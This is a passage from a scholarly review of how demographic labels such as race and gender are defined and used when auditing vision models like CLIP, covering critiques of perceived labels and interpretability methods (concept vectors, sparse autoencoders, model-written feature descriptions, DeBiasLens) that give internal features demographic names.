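Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a personal attribute like height. They describe it as a relation between people and institutions, created and still maintained by laws, censuses and segregation. Benthall and Haynes give as examples two US court cases from a time when being white could qualify an immigrant for citizenship. In 1922 Takao Ozawa, born in Japan, lost his case because he was not "Caucasian". In 1923 Bhagat Singh Thind, born in Punjab, lost his because the court decided that he was not white, even though it accepted that he was Caucasian. The rule changed within a year for reasons unrelated to either man's appearance.

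Benthall and Haynes conclude that a race label records how somebody classified a person at a particular time and place, not a "ground truth" about that person. They therefore want every label to come with a record of who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances. An auditor using FairFace cannot get this information.

Hanna and colleagues instead propose dividing race into several dimensions, following the sociologist Wendy Roth, and matching each one to the outcomes it suits. Racial identity is a person's answer to an open question, while self-classification is the box the person ticks on a form. Observed race is what others take the person to be, on sight or after hearing an accent and a surname. Reflected race is what people believe others take them to be. Phenotype covers physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. A person's race can differ from one dimension to another,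 so an auditor who picks an unsuitable dimension may underestimate a disparity.

Keyes makes the equivalent critique of gender labels, based on 58 papers about software that recognises gender from images. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be transgender. Keyes also counted implicit assumptions, so a paper that used only the labels "male" and "female" without comment counted as binary. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what the systems could represent than of what the researchers believed. Whatever the researchers believed, an annotator who has only those two labels cannot label a non-binary person correctly.

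Keyes also criticises some researchers for citing an average confidence score of 95% as evidence that such software labels gender well. The score measures how clearly a face fits the software's definition of gender, but not whether that definition describes the person correctly.

*How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 face-analysis image databases. The race categories followed no consistent scheme, and the gender categories were often just male and female. Most creators cited no source for their categories and did not describe how annotators applied them. Users of such a database cannot assess whether its labels are valid, because they do not know what the labels were meant to measure. This criticism applies much less to FACET, MIAP and FHIBE, whose creators state what their labels describe.

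Recent work extends the argument from demographic labels to AI evaluation in general. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science. They separate debates about concepts from debates about how to measure them. In an audit, what "gender" should mean is a conceptual question, and whether a vote of three annotators captures that meaning is a measurement question. People without technical training, including those the audit is about, can take part in the conceptual debate. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) attributes vague targets, such as "general intelligence", partly to the open-ended design of these systems, and "bias" can be just as vague a target for an audit.

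*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, recommends describing how a model's responses are distributed instead of giving it a score. It compares models' answers with an international survey of values and produces a profile for each model. A demographic audit could similarly report a disparity twice, once with perceived labels and once with self-reported ones. Any difference between the two results would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of construct.

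### When appearance is the right construct

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He et al., 2024) calls most demographic annotations proxies for "the real values", which assumes that the real value is how the pictured person identifies. To study some harms, however, an auditor needs to know how the person looks to others, and an annotator can provide that. A vision model receives only pixels, so two people who look the same in a photograph get the same output, however they identify. People also discriminate on sight. A guard might follow a customer around a shop because she looks Black, whether or not she identifies as Black.

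Hanna and colleagues criticize race labels, but they also supply much of this argument. They write that race as observed from appearance suits the study of racial profiling and of discrimination in public places. They also note that in computer vision, observed race is nearly the same as phenotype, because a vision system can only "see" physical features.

If CLIP labels some doctors in FACET as nurses because they look like women, then the dataset's labels for gender presentation describe the property relevant to the gap between male and female doctors. Self-reports could obscure the effect, because a woman whom most strangers take for a man would be counted as a woman, although the model probably treats her as it treats men.

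But a model that sees only pixels can still treat self-identified groups differently. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an image $x$, scored as a number, and let $S$ be the gender that the pictured person reports. The average outcome for group $s$ is

$$E[f(X)\mid S=s]=\sum_x f(x)\,P(x\mid S=s)$$

The model never receives $S$, but the averages can still differ between groups because some appearances are more common in one group than in another. Suppose a captioning model calls 90 of 100 women "woman" and the other 10 "man". If annotators label all 100 the same way the model does, the model scores 100% against their labels. It scores 90% against the women's own answers, and all the errors are on the ten women who look least the way the annotators expect women to look.

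Scheuerman and colleagues report that commercial gender classifiers consistently performed worse on transgender people than on others. An audit that uses only perceived labels cannot detect this gap, because those labels don't record who is transgender. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat an apparently perfect score on gender tags as a warning sign, because nobody can determine gender perfectly from appearance. Such a score suggests that the annotators and the model share assumptions.

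The suitable label therefore depends on the auditor's question:

| Question | Construct | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank people lower because they look Black? | Race as observed on sight | Judgements of several annotators |
| Does the model use the right pronoun in a caption? | Gender identity | Pronouns that the person gave |
| Does the model make more errors on dark skin? | Phenotype | Skin tone as it appears in the picture |
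| Does a hiring tool repeat employers' racial discrimination? | Race as observed through name, accent and appearance | More than a photograph can provide |

The last row follows Hanna and colleagues, who match workplace and housing discrimination to race as people perceive it after some interaction.

Auditors who choose perceived labels must also specify whose perception they mean. Benthall and Haynes mention people of European ancestry who move from Latin America to the United States and are then seen as Hispanic. Their faces are the same, but the people looking at them use different categories. FairFace's labels record how workers on one online marketplace perceived faces. In a study of policing, for example, those labels are valid only to the extent that police officers would perceive the faces the same way.

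The premise that a model sees only pixels is also less true of training, because CLIP learned from images paired with text. Some of the people who wrote that text presumably knew the person pictured or were describing themselves, so what CLIP learned about gender may reflect self-description as well as appearance.

Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-reports for demographic attributes. They call inferring race or gender from other evidence "fraught", even for researchers who carefully check reliability and validity. Their worry about harm is reasonable, but self-reports would measure the wrong construct in a study of how strangers perceive someone. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible. This would let an auditor use both self-reported and perceived labels, although it costs more and few image collections allow it.

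### The cost of refusing to categorise

Benthall and Haynes describe the choice of whether to drop such doubtful categories as a dilemma. Using them reinforces the idea that race is a natural property of people, but designers who ignore race can no longer measure racial inequality, so their systems are likely to reproduce it.

The best-known audit in the field shows both why demographic labels are needed and how hard it can be to know what they measure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software did not take race as an input, but it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The reporters could show this only because the local sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the office had determined race, and he did not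 know. The labels could have come from the defendants' own answers, older records or an officer's visual impression.

Benthall and Haynes propose an alternative to racial labels, in which an algorithm uses data on where people live and whom they know to find groups that society has segregated by appearance, class or ancestry. Designers would then require fair treatment across those groups, without giving them racial names.

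Hanna and colleagues raise three objections. First, people sort one another by race, so a substitute for race doesn't measure what needs measuring. Second, groups derived from housing patterns may mean little in a study of courts or schools. Third, people will interpret the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic ancestry tests interpret their results as race despite geneticists' warnings.

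Katzman and colleagues find a similar conflict in software that tags photographs. Removing tags for social groups avoids presenting those groups as natural categories, but it can also erase them from the description of a photograph. For example, tagging a photograph of a women's suffrage march with only "people", "walking" and "street" leaves out the reason for the march. They suggest that developers of a tool for blind users might consider such omissions worse than an occasional wrong tag, while developers of a social network might consider the wrong tag worse.

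The argument from unmeasured disparities is strong, but it shows only that auditors need some way to group people. It does not show that an undocumented race label is good enough, or that auditors may report a perceived category as an identity.

### A consistent measure of a stereotype

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) examines sexual orientation, an extreme case of a category that models represent consistently although a face does not show it. The researchers asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each of 1,002 AI-generated faces look gay or straight, in combination with one of four racial or ethnic groups. Their instructions forbade flags, symbols and extra people. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the "gay" images from the "straight" ones.

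The classifiers were right 83 to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split images from a single category into two sets as a control, the classifiers could barely tell the sets apart (50 to 53%). Accuracy was still 85% on images cropped to the face, so backgrounds did not explain the result. Facial expression explained part of it, since the models had generated different expressions for the two categories and accuracy fell to 72% among images with fairly neutral expressions. For faces that looked female, hair accounted for about 49% of what a classifier relied on, compared with 22 to 27% for faces that looked male. Datta and colleagues connect this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

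These results are reliable in that two kinds of classifier gave similar figures, and so did images from a third model, Qwen (84 to 90%). But the original faces don't belong to real people, so there was no sexual orientation for a classifier to get right. The classifiers detected which instruction the image model had received, which makes their accuracy good evidence that each model has a consistent visual stereotype of gay people. The Google and OpenAI models refused to answer when the researchers showed them a single photograph and asked whether the person was gay or straight.

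Other researchers have claimed to predict orientation from photographs of real people. Datta and colleagues cite critics who attribute this apparent success to the way people present themselves, which varies between cultures. A classifier that depends on such cues could fail in another country or decade, even if it worked where its developers tested it.

A second experiment shows how easily a classifier can pick up something other than the intended trait. The researchers asked for faces that looked as if the person did or did not have a criminal record, and a classifier separated OpenAI's images with about 97% accuracy. They discovered only by looking at the images that this figure largely reflected police backdrops and booking placards. When they forbade these and repeated the experiment, accuracy fell to 86%. For Google's model, it was 77%.

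The study is limited as evidence about audits because it shows what image generators draw when a user asks for a category, not which internal features respond to ordinary photographs. It also does not show whether people would see the difference that the classifiers detected. Datta and colleagues chose not to ask human annotators to judge anyone's orientation, because doing so would repeat the practice they criticise.

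The defence of perceived labels applies even here. An attacker may target a man for looking gay, whatever his orientation, and a researcher studying such attacks would need a label for how he looks. That label would be a valid measure of whether he looks gay to these annotators, but not of whether he is gay. The same distinction applies to race. When Datta and colleagues repeated their test on images edited to look Hispanic or White, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time. The faces still didn't belong to real people, so this figure, too, measures how differently the model draws the two groups.

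## How does an internal feature get a demographic name?

An auditor can give an internal feature a name such as "woman" by training a classifier on labelled pictures, comparing a unit's average activity between labelled groups, matching the feature against words, or having another AI model describe the images that activate it most. All four methods rely on human judgements about gender, race and age, but these judgements come from different people and enter the process at different points.

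### Directions learned from example pictures

A concept activation vector turns a set of example pictures into a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method for image classifiers. The auditor collects pictures that show a concept, such as faces labelled female, and a comparison set, often of random pictures. The auditor then fits a linear probe that separates the two sets by their activations $h$ at one layer. The boundary between the two sets consists of the points where

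$$w\cdot h+b=0$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary because any two points $h_1$ and $h_2$ on the boundary satisfy $w\cdot(h_1-h_2)=0$. Scaling $w$ to length 1 and pointing it towards the concept's examples gives the concept activation vector $v_C$.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, Kim and colleagues calculate whether a small step along it would raise the model's score $s_k$ for a category $k$, given an image $x$:

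$$S(x)=\nabla s_k(h(x))\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of the category's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If a step towards "female" raises the model's score for "apron" in 90 of 100 apron images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Kim and colleagues applied this method to two well-known classifiers, neither of which had gender or race categories. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the "apron" category. A racial concept influenced the "ping-pong ball" category, and its influence grew in the layers nearer the output.

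Human judgement enters mainly through the example pictures. For some concepts Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine, and for gender they point to existing labelled face collections. The comparison pictures also matter, because if they include landscapes and cars, a "female" vector will partly separate pictures of people from pictures without them. They suggest training related concepts against each other, for example female faces against male ones. This removes the problem but builds a two-gender scheme into the vector.

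Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removes meaningless vectors but cannot detect a wrong name. Pictures of long-haired women would give consistent scores whether the auditor called the concept "female" or "long hair".

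Later papers describe further weaknesses. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a concept's vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines how the vector varies when the random pictures change. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the score can also have a large variance because each image counts as either 0 or 1. An image whose $S(x)$ is close to zero can switch between 0 and 1 after a tiny change in the vector.

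### Comparing average activity between groups

A sparse autoencoder already supplies candidate features, so the auditor only has to choose among them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this with CelebA's labels. Let $z_j(x)$ be the activity of unit $j$ for image $x$, $A$ the images with a given label, and $\bar{A}$ the rest. They selected the units

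$$F=\Big\{\,j:\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in A} z_j(x)>\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\bar{A}} z_j(x)+\tau\Big\}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ sets how large the difference must be.

Joseph and colleagues wanted CLIP to classify gender without relying on hair colour, so they set the autoencoder units labelled "blond" to zero. In the best layers, this raised accuracy for the worst-classified combination of gender and hair colour from 77.8% to 81.1%. Zeroing ordinary neurons chosen by the same rule in those layers left accuracy at 77.8%, which suggests that the autoencoder had isolated something the neurons had not.

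Hair labels and gender labels both shaped the group of units called "blond". The hair labels determined the averages. Joseph and colleagues then tried many values of $\tau$ and kept the one that gave the best gender classification on a separate set of images, so the gender labels helped decide how many units counted as "blond". They acknowledge in a footnote that gender is not binary, but keep CelebA's two categories because the benchmark is standard.

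Comparing group averages can also give a demographic name to a unit that responds to something else. Suppose a unit has activity 1 for long hair and 0 otherwise, and that 80% of the people labelled female and 10% of those labelled male have long hair. Its average activity is 0.8 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. If the threshold for the difference is below 0.7, this hair unit counts as a "female" unit, even if every gender label is correct.

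Both of these routes can produce only names for which someone has labelled pictures. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes the same limit in Network Dissection, perhaps the first automatic method for describing neurons in vision models, because it needs images with detailed concept annotations. A later method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It can take its labels from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, so nobody has to annotate the images. What counts as a dog then depends on SigLIP and the text it was trained on.

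### Matching units with words

CLIP places words and images in one space, so an auditor can also compare a unit with words directly. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Instead of the single fixed number of active units in an ordinary TopK autoencoder, it learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from several numbers of units at once, $k_1<k_2<\dots<k_n$, by minimising

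$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ most active units. The version they used to study bias gives the largest weights $\alpha_i$ to the shortest lists, so that the most active units capture broad concepts and the others add detail. It had 6,144 units, of which about 1,050 were active for an average image, and it missed only 0.7% of the variance.

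To name unit $j$, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared its direction $p_j$ (its column in the decoder matrix) with CLIP's vector $t(v)$ for every word $v$ in a vocabulary $V$ and looked for the closest:

$$\text{name}(j)=\underset{v\in V}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(p_j,\,t(v)\big)$$

The vocabulary consisted of the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of images and texts from the web, so nobody had to label any images.

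Every unit has a closest word, even when the match is poor, so Zaigrajew and colleagues kept a name only if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.42 and was more than twice that of the second-best match. They allowed each unit one name and also inspected the leading matches by hand. 140 units, or 2.3% of the total, received a valid name. Ordinary TopK autoencoders of the same size had between 134 and 238 named units, and autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty had between 8 and 97.

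So at least 900 of the roughly 1,050 units active for an average image have no name, though they may still have a meaning. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that the vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and many words with little meaning. Taken literally, their second check would reject a unit that matched "woman" and "lady" almost equally well. An auditor who finds no unit named "woman" therefore cannot conclude that the autoencoder lacks a unit for that concept.

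The cut-off of 0.42 also rests on human inspection. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted a constant, $b_{\text{pre}}$, from the word vectors, as the standard method prescribes, the best cosines were only about 0.15 to 0.2. Without the subtraction they were much higher, though over 95% of words kept the same best-matching unit. The researchers chose the version whose scores fitted their own judgement of the matches.

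Single words can be ambiguous even when the match is good. One unit that passed every check is named "alcoholic", but the captions that activate it most are about beer, bars and bottles. A reader who saw only the name might think the unit represents a kind of person. "Black", another word in the analysis, could refer to hair, clothing or race.

### Beards, glasses and blonde hair in CelebA

Zaigrajew and colleagues then used the named units to look for gender bias. They trained a simple classifier that predicted CelebA's gender label from CLIP's image vectors almost perfectly. They then compared the activity of six named units ("bearded", "blondes", "glasses", "black", "hair" and "ginger") with the predicted gender. "Bearded" was clearly associated with a male prediction and "blondes" with a female one, while "glasses" was modestly associated with a male one.

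To test whether these units affected the classifier, they started with one picture of a woman and one of a man, increased each unit's activity, and converted the result back into a CLIP vector. Increasing the "bearded" or "glasses" unit moved the prediction towards male, and increasing the "blonde" unit moved it towards female. In each case the probability eventually levelled off.

The beard result is hardly evidence of unfairness, since a beard is a good guide to how annotators label someone's gender. The glasses result is more interesting because glasses should not affect a gender prediction, but two pictures cannot show how often they do. The name "blondes" is also ambiguous, because English speakers use that spelling mostly for women. The unit may respond to blonde women in particular, and its association with "female" would then partly follow from what it detects. Zaigrajew and colleagues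 checked that the CelebA pictures that activated the unit most showed blonde hair, but if most of them show women, they cannot settle whether the unit responds to blonde hair in general or only to blonde women.

This analysis used words to name traits such as beards, so it didn't need CelebA's unreliable beard labels. It still depended on the gender labels that CelebA's annotators supplied, because the classifier learned "male" and "female" from them.

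CLIP's vector for "woman" reflects how the people who wrote its training captions used that word, and they had no common instructions. Their captions may draw on self-description as well as appearance, so a unit named by its similarity to "woman" may mix gender identity with perceived gender in unknown proportions.

### A category scheme without labelled images

Sparse Embedding Modulation, a method for reducing bias in CLIP, shows how demographic categories can come from text alone. In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 units on the CLIP vectors of 8.5 million captions. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 sentences for each demographic group, such as "A portrait of a man", and 328 neutral sentences about people, animals and places.

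For each group $c$, they calculated the median activity $m_c(j)$ of unit $j$ over the group's sentences. A general score, $G_c(j)$, is the share of neutral sentences for which the unit's activity is below $m_c(j)$. A specific score, $P_c(j)$, is the same share among the sentences about other groups. The unit's bias score combines the two:

$$B(j)=\max_c\,\min\big(G_c(j),\,P_c(j)\big)$$

A unit that responds to men but not women might score 0.95 for $G$ and 0.9 for $P$, which gives $B=0.9$. A unit that responds to people of any gender might also have $G=0.95$, but its response to one gender would exceed its response to only about half of the sentences about the other, so $B$ would be about 0.5.

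When a user enters a query such as "a photo of a criminal", a relevance score $R(j)$ records the share of neutral sentences for which the unit is less active than it is for the query. The method then gives the unit the weight

$$M(j)=\big(1+R(j)-B(j)\big)^2$$

With $R=0.2$ and $B=0.9$, the weight is 0.09, so the unit's adjusted activity is 9% of its original activity for the query plus 91% of its typical activity for neutral sentences.

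This method doesn't require annotators to look at photographs, but someone still has to decide which groups to include. Guimard and colleagues used two genders and the seven racial groups from FairFace. A unit that responded only to descriptions of non-binary people would receive a low bias score, because no sentence in the list would activate it. The sentences also imply a definition of race. One of Gemini's examples, "A person with East Asian facial features", defines race by physical appearance rather than identity or ancestry.

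Guimard and colleagues also tested a version that needs no sentences about groups. It uses paraphrases of the query to find relevant units and weakens the rest. The table gives Max Skew on FairFace for queries about stereotypes, where lower is better:

| CLIP model | Attribute | Original | With group sentences | Without group sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Race | 0.795 | 0.749 | 0.691 |
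| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Gender | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.268 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Race | 0.798 | 0.706 | 0.624 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Gender | 0.326 | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Identifying demographic units helped only for gender in the larger model. In the other three comparisons, the version that ignored demographic categories did better. On UTKFace, another face collection, the version with group sentences slightly increased Max Skew for race in the smaller model, from 0.475 to 0.501. BendVLM, an older method that uses labelled images, reduced gender skew on FairFace much further, to 0.105 in the smaller model. But its reference images also came from FairFace, so any patterns in how that dataset was labelled would affect both the method and its evaluation.

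In a separate experiment, Guimard and colleagues tested how well the autoencoder separates gender from occupation. They wrote sentences that each combined a gender with one of 100 occupations, so every label was correct by construction. They trained a classifier to recognise the occupation, then tried to predict the gender from its scores alone. In the smaller model, these predictions were correct 92.3% of the time with ordinary CLIP vectors and 80.0% with the autoencoder's units, compared with 50% by guessing. The autoencoder reduced the overlap between gender and occupation, but much of it remained.

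### Descriptions written by another model

The last route requires no list of names. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A vision model computes a unit's activity at many positions in an image $I$, and a function $g$ combines these values $f_i(I)$ into one score for unit $i$:

$$S_i(I)=g\big(f_i(I)\big)$$

The researcher gives the $k$ highest-scoring images and a written prompt to a second model, which describes what the images have in common. The researcher chooses the image collection and the prompt, but the words come from the second model. If that model usually labels people with long hair as women, it may describe a unit that responds to long hair as "women".

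Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions are accurate in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. After one model had described a unit, they gave GPT-4.1 the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the unit, and asked it which images fit the description. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of activating images found. Guessing would score about 50%.

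Descriptions of units from computer-generated faces scored 48% when based on a single example and 61% when based on 24. The best set-up reached 67%, and the best results for tissue samples and satellite images were 70% and 71%. These scores are well above chance, but too low for an auditor to safely rely on the description of an individual unit.

Descriptions scored much higher for features with a known meaning than for autoencoder units. Meissen and colleagues trained linear probes on known attributes of the generated faces and had a model describe the resulting directions. The descriptions scored 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the attributes' true names, so the describing model can produce a good name when the feature has one. The lower scores for autoencoder units could mean the descriptions are poor or the units have no simple meaning.

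The images that activate a unit most are not always the best evidence of its meaning. In tissue samples, one unit for pale staining was most active for empty slides. Descriptions based on the most extreme tissue images scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for descriptions based on a wider range of activity. For the generated faces, images with stronger activation gave better descriptions, which Meissen and colleagues attribute to the lack of outliers in that collection. Photographs of real people are less controlled, so an auditor should probably include moderately activating images.

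A wrong name can also score high. Suppose a unit responds to long hair, and women appear in 90 of the 100 test images that activate it and in 10 of the 100 that do not. The description "woman" would score 90%. GPT-4.1 judged all the descriptions and wrote many of them, so a tendency to equate long hair with women could affect both steps without lowering the score.

Meissen and colleagues tried to separate overlapping traits by generating pairs of images that differed only in the feature under study. Compared with random contrasting images, these pairs raised the score of one describing model, GPT-4.1, from 65.9% to 67.2% on faces, but lowered the score of another, Qwen3-VL, from 66.9% to 64.7%.

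*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. GPT-5.6-Terra was given pairs of images that looked similar to the vision model but activated a unit very differently, and had to pick the more activating one. The images showed birds, cars and everyday objects, not people. Given only a written description of what activates the unit, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 59 to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6-Terra had itself written the descriptions from highly activating images. Given the most activating images instead of a description, it was right 61 to 75% of the time. Adding images that barely activated the unit raised this to 68 to 77%.

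They also changed a unit's activity and converted the result back into a picture to see what the unit adds to an image. These pictures improved accuracy by one or two percentage points in most settings, even when the model already had both kinds of example. In principle, an auditor could use such pictures to see whether strengthening a "female" unit lengthens a person's hair or changes their face.

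The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality cannot replace such tests. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each unit and then predict, from the description and captions of image patches, how strongly each patch would activate it. Their score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and they validated it in a user study. Measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity did not correlate with this score or with one another. An autoencoder that reconstructs CLIP's activations almost perfectly may still have units that nobody can describe accurately.

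## Do feature names carry over the annotators' judgements?

In DeBiasLens, An and colleagues use FairFace's labels twice for CLIP's image encoder, first to choose the units they call "social neurons" and then to compute the bias score.

### How DeBiasLens chooses a "female" unit

An and colleagues attach the autoencoder to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder, or both. It has eight units for every number in the encoder's output and keeps only the 20 most active for each input. The image version learns from FairFace's 86,744 training photographs.

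The labels come in after training. Take a group $g$, such as the faces labelled female, with $S_g$ images, and let $x_{i,j}$ be the activity of unit $j$ for image $i$. The unit counts as effective for the group if it is active on at least a share $\tau$ of the images:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S_g}\mathbb{I}\big(x_{i,j}\neq 0\big)\ \ge\ \lfloor \tau S_g\rfloor$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If $\mathcal{E}_g$ is the set of effective units for group $g$, An and colleagues then remove every unit that is also effective for another group $h$:

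$$\mathcal{N}_g=\mathcal{E}_g\setminus\bigcup_{h\neq g}\mathcal{E}_h$$

They pick the remaining unit with the highest average activity over the group. They set $\tau$ to 0.9, so a "female" unit is active on at least 90% of the faces labelled female and on fewer than 90% of the faces labelled male.

A small difference between groups is enough to meet the second condition. A unit that is active on 91% of the faces labelled female and 89% of those labelled male would pass. With seven racial groups, a unit could qualify as "East Asian" even if it is also active on 89% of the faces labelled Southeast Asian. Picking the most active unit probably favours clearer cases, but the rule doesn't guarantee them.

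### An example with hair length

Suppose an auditor has photographs of 500 people who describe themselves as women and 500 who describe themselves as men. The annotators label everyone with long hair female and everyone else male. If 88% of the women and 12% of the men have long hair, the annotators label 440 women and 60 men as female, and 60 women and 440 men as male.

Now suppose that the autoencoder has learned two relevant units, one active for every self-reported woman and no man, and the other active for everyone with long hair. The DeBiasLens rule treats them as follows:

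| The unit is active for | Faces labelled female | Faces labelled male | Result at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported women | 88% | 12% | Rejected |
| People with long hair | 100% | 0% | Named "female" |

With self-reported labels, the results would be reversed. The hair unit would fail because it would be active on only 88% of the women, and the other unit would pass with 100%. A real unit is very unlikely to match people's self-descriptions exactly, since the model receives only pixels, but one that combined many cues could come closer than hair length does.

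Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 80%, both units would pass, but if both have activity 1 when active, the hair unit would get the name because its average over the faces labelled female is higher (1 compared with 0.88). At 10%, which An and colleagues call optimal in one analysis, the unit for self-reported women would fail because it is active on 12% of the faces labelled male, so it would count as effective for both groups.

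A unit that tracked self-reported gender perfectly would pass a 90% threshold only if at least 90% of the people labelled female identified themselves as women. Annotators' labels may well match self-reports that often for gender in clear photographs. Nobody can check this for a FairFace category such as Latino, because the dataset contains no self-reports.

### The same labels in an output-only test

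An auditor who never looks inside the model has the same difficulty. Suppose that a model recommends 70% of the men and 50% of the women in the example for a job interview, whatever their hair length. The true gap by self-report is 20 percentage points. The group labelled female contains 88% women and 12% men, so the auditor finds a rate of

$$0.88\times 50\%+0.12\times 70\%=52.4\%$$

for that group. The rate for the group labelled male is 67.6%, so the measured gap is 15.2 points. In general, the labels shrink the true gap $D$ to

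$$D\times\big[P(\text{woman}\mid\text{labelled female})-P(\text{woman}\mid\text{labelled male})\big]$$

which is 20 × (0.88 − 0.12), or 15.2.

If the model responds to hair instead, the two gaps are reversed. Suppose it recommends 70% of people with short hair and 50% of people with long hair. The annotators' labels follow hair length, so they show the full 20-point gap, while self-reports show 15.2 points. The label errors are related to the cue the model uses, which makes this an example of differential label error. Such error can make a disparity look larger than it is by self-report, and correcting for it requires information about the errors that the labels alone do not contain.

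If an internal auditor switched off the hair unit, the gap would fall to zero under either set of labels. The auditor would have found the real cause of the disparity but given it the wrong name. Calling it a "female" unit would suggest that the model disadvantages women as such, when the model treats the 60 short-haired women like the men and the 60 long-haired men like the women. The auditor could discover this by testing the unit on those 120 people, but that requires labels for hair as well as self-reports.

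### Hair, glasses and medical practice

Hair length affects gender classifiers. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports 92% accuracy for dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% for those with short hair. Accuracy still differed between groups when the researchers cropped out the hair, so hair was not the only cue.

Researchers often cannot separate the effects of hair length and gender using ordinary photographs. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) points out that PPB, a benchmark of faces, includes few men with long hair and few light-skinned women with short hair, which makes measurements for those groups unreliable. The study therefore used generated faces matched on other attributes. Shorter hair raised the error rate for women but made almost no difference for men.

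The "female" unit that DeBiasLens found after training on CelebA also responded to a hairstyle. This closely resembles the invented example, except that the unit seems to have responded to both women and the hairstyle. However, the only evidence is the set of images that activated the unit most. An and colleagues did not measure how it responded to women with other hairstyles.

An and colleagues found a similar mixture in text. They trained an autoencoder on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, and its "male" unit also responded to the idea of a practice. One biography in their slides describes a doctor who "has been practicing for 46 years". Even if every biography containing the word "he" had the right gender label, the unit would still be partly about medicine.

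Even the units learned from FairFace were not purely demographic. In the supplement by An and colleagues, people gave two names to each of five such units, including "East Asian" with "Glasses" and "South Asian" with "Smiling". If an auditor shortened the first pair to "East Asian", readers would not know that people wearing glasses had helped to define the unit.

### FairFace's labels in the headline result

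The main CLIP experiment measures gender bias in image search with Max Skew, here multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. An and colleagues reported these results for four kinds of query:

| CLIP model | Gender units switched off in | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Neither encoder | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
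| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | Both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Neither encoder | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Image encoder | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Text encoder | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Both | 16.2 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |

The skew fell in most cases, sometimes by more than half. BendVLM, an older method, did better than DeBiasLens in the smaller model on occupations (10.2) and activities (9.8).

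An and colleagues trained the image version on one part of FairFace and tested it on another. This split guards against selecting units that fit only particular images, but not against a habit of the workers who labelled both parts. If those workers often relied on hair to choose a label, the method would tend to select units that respond to hair, and switching those units off would tend to balance the search results by hair.

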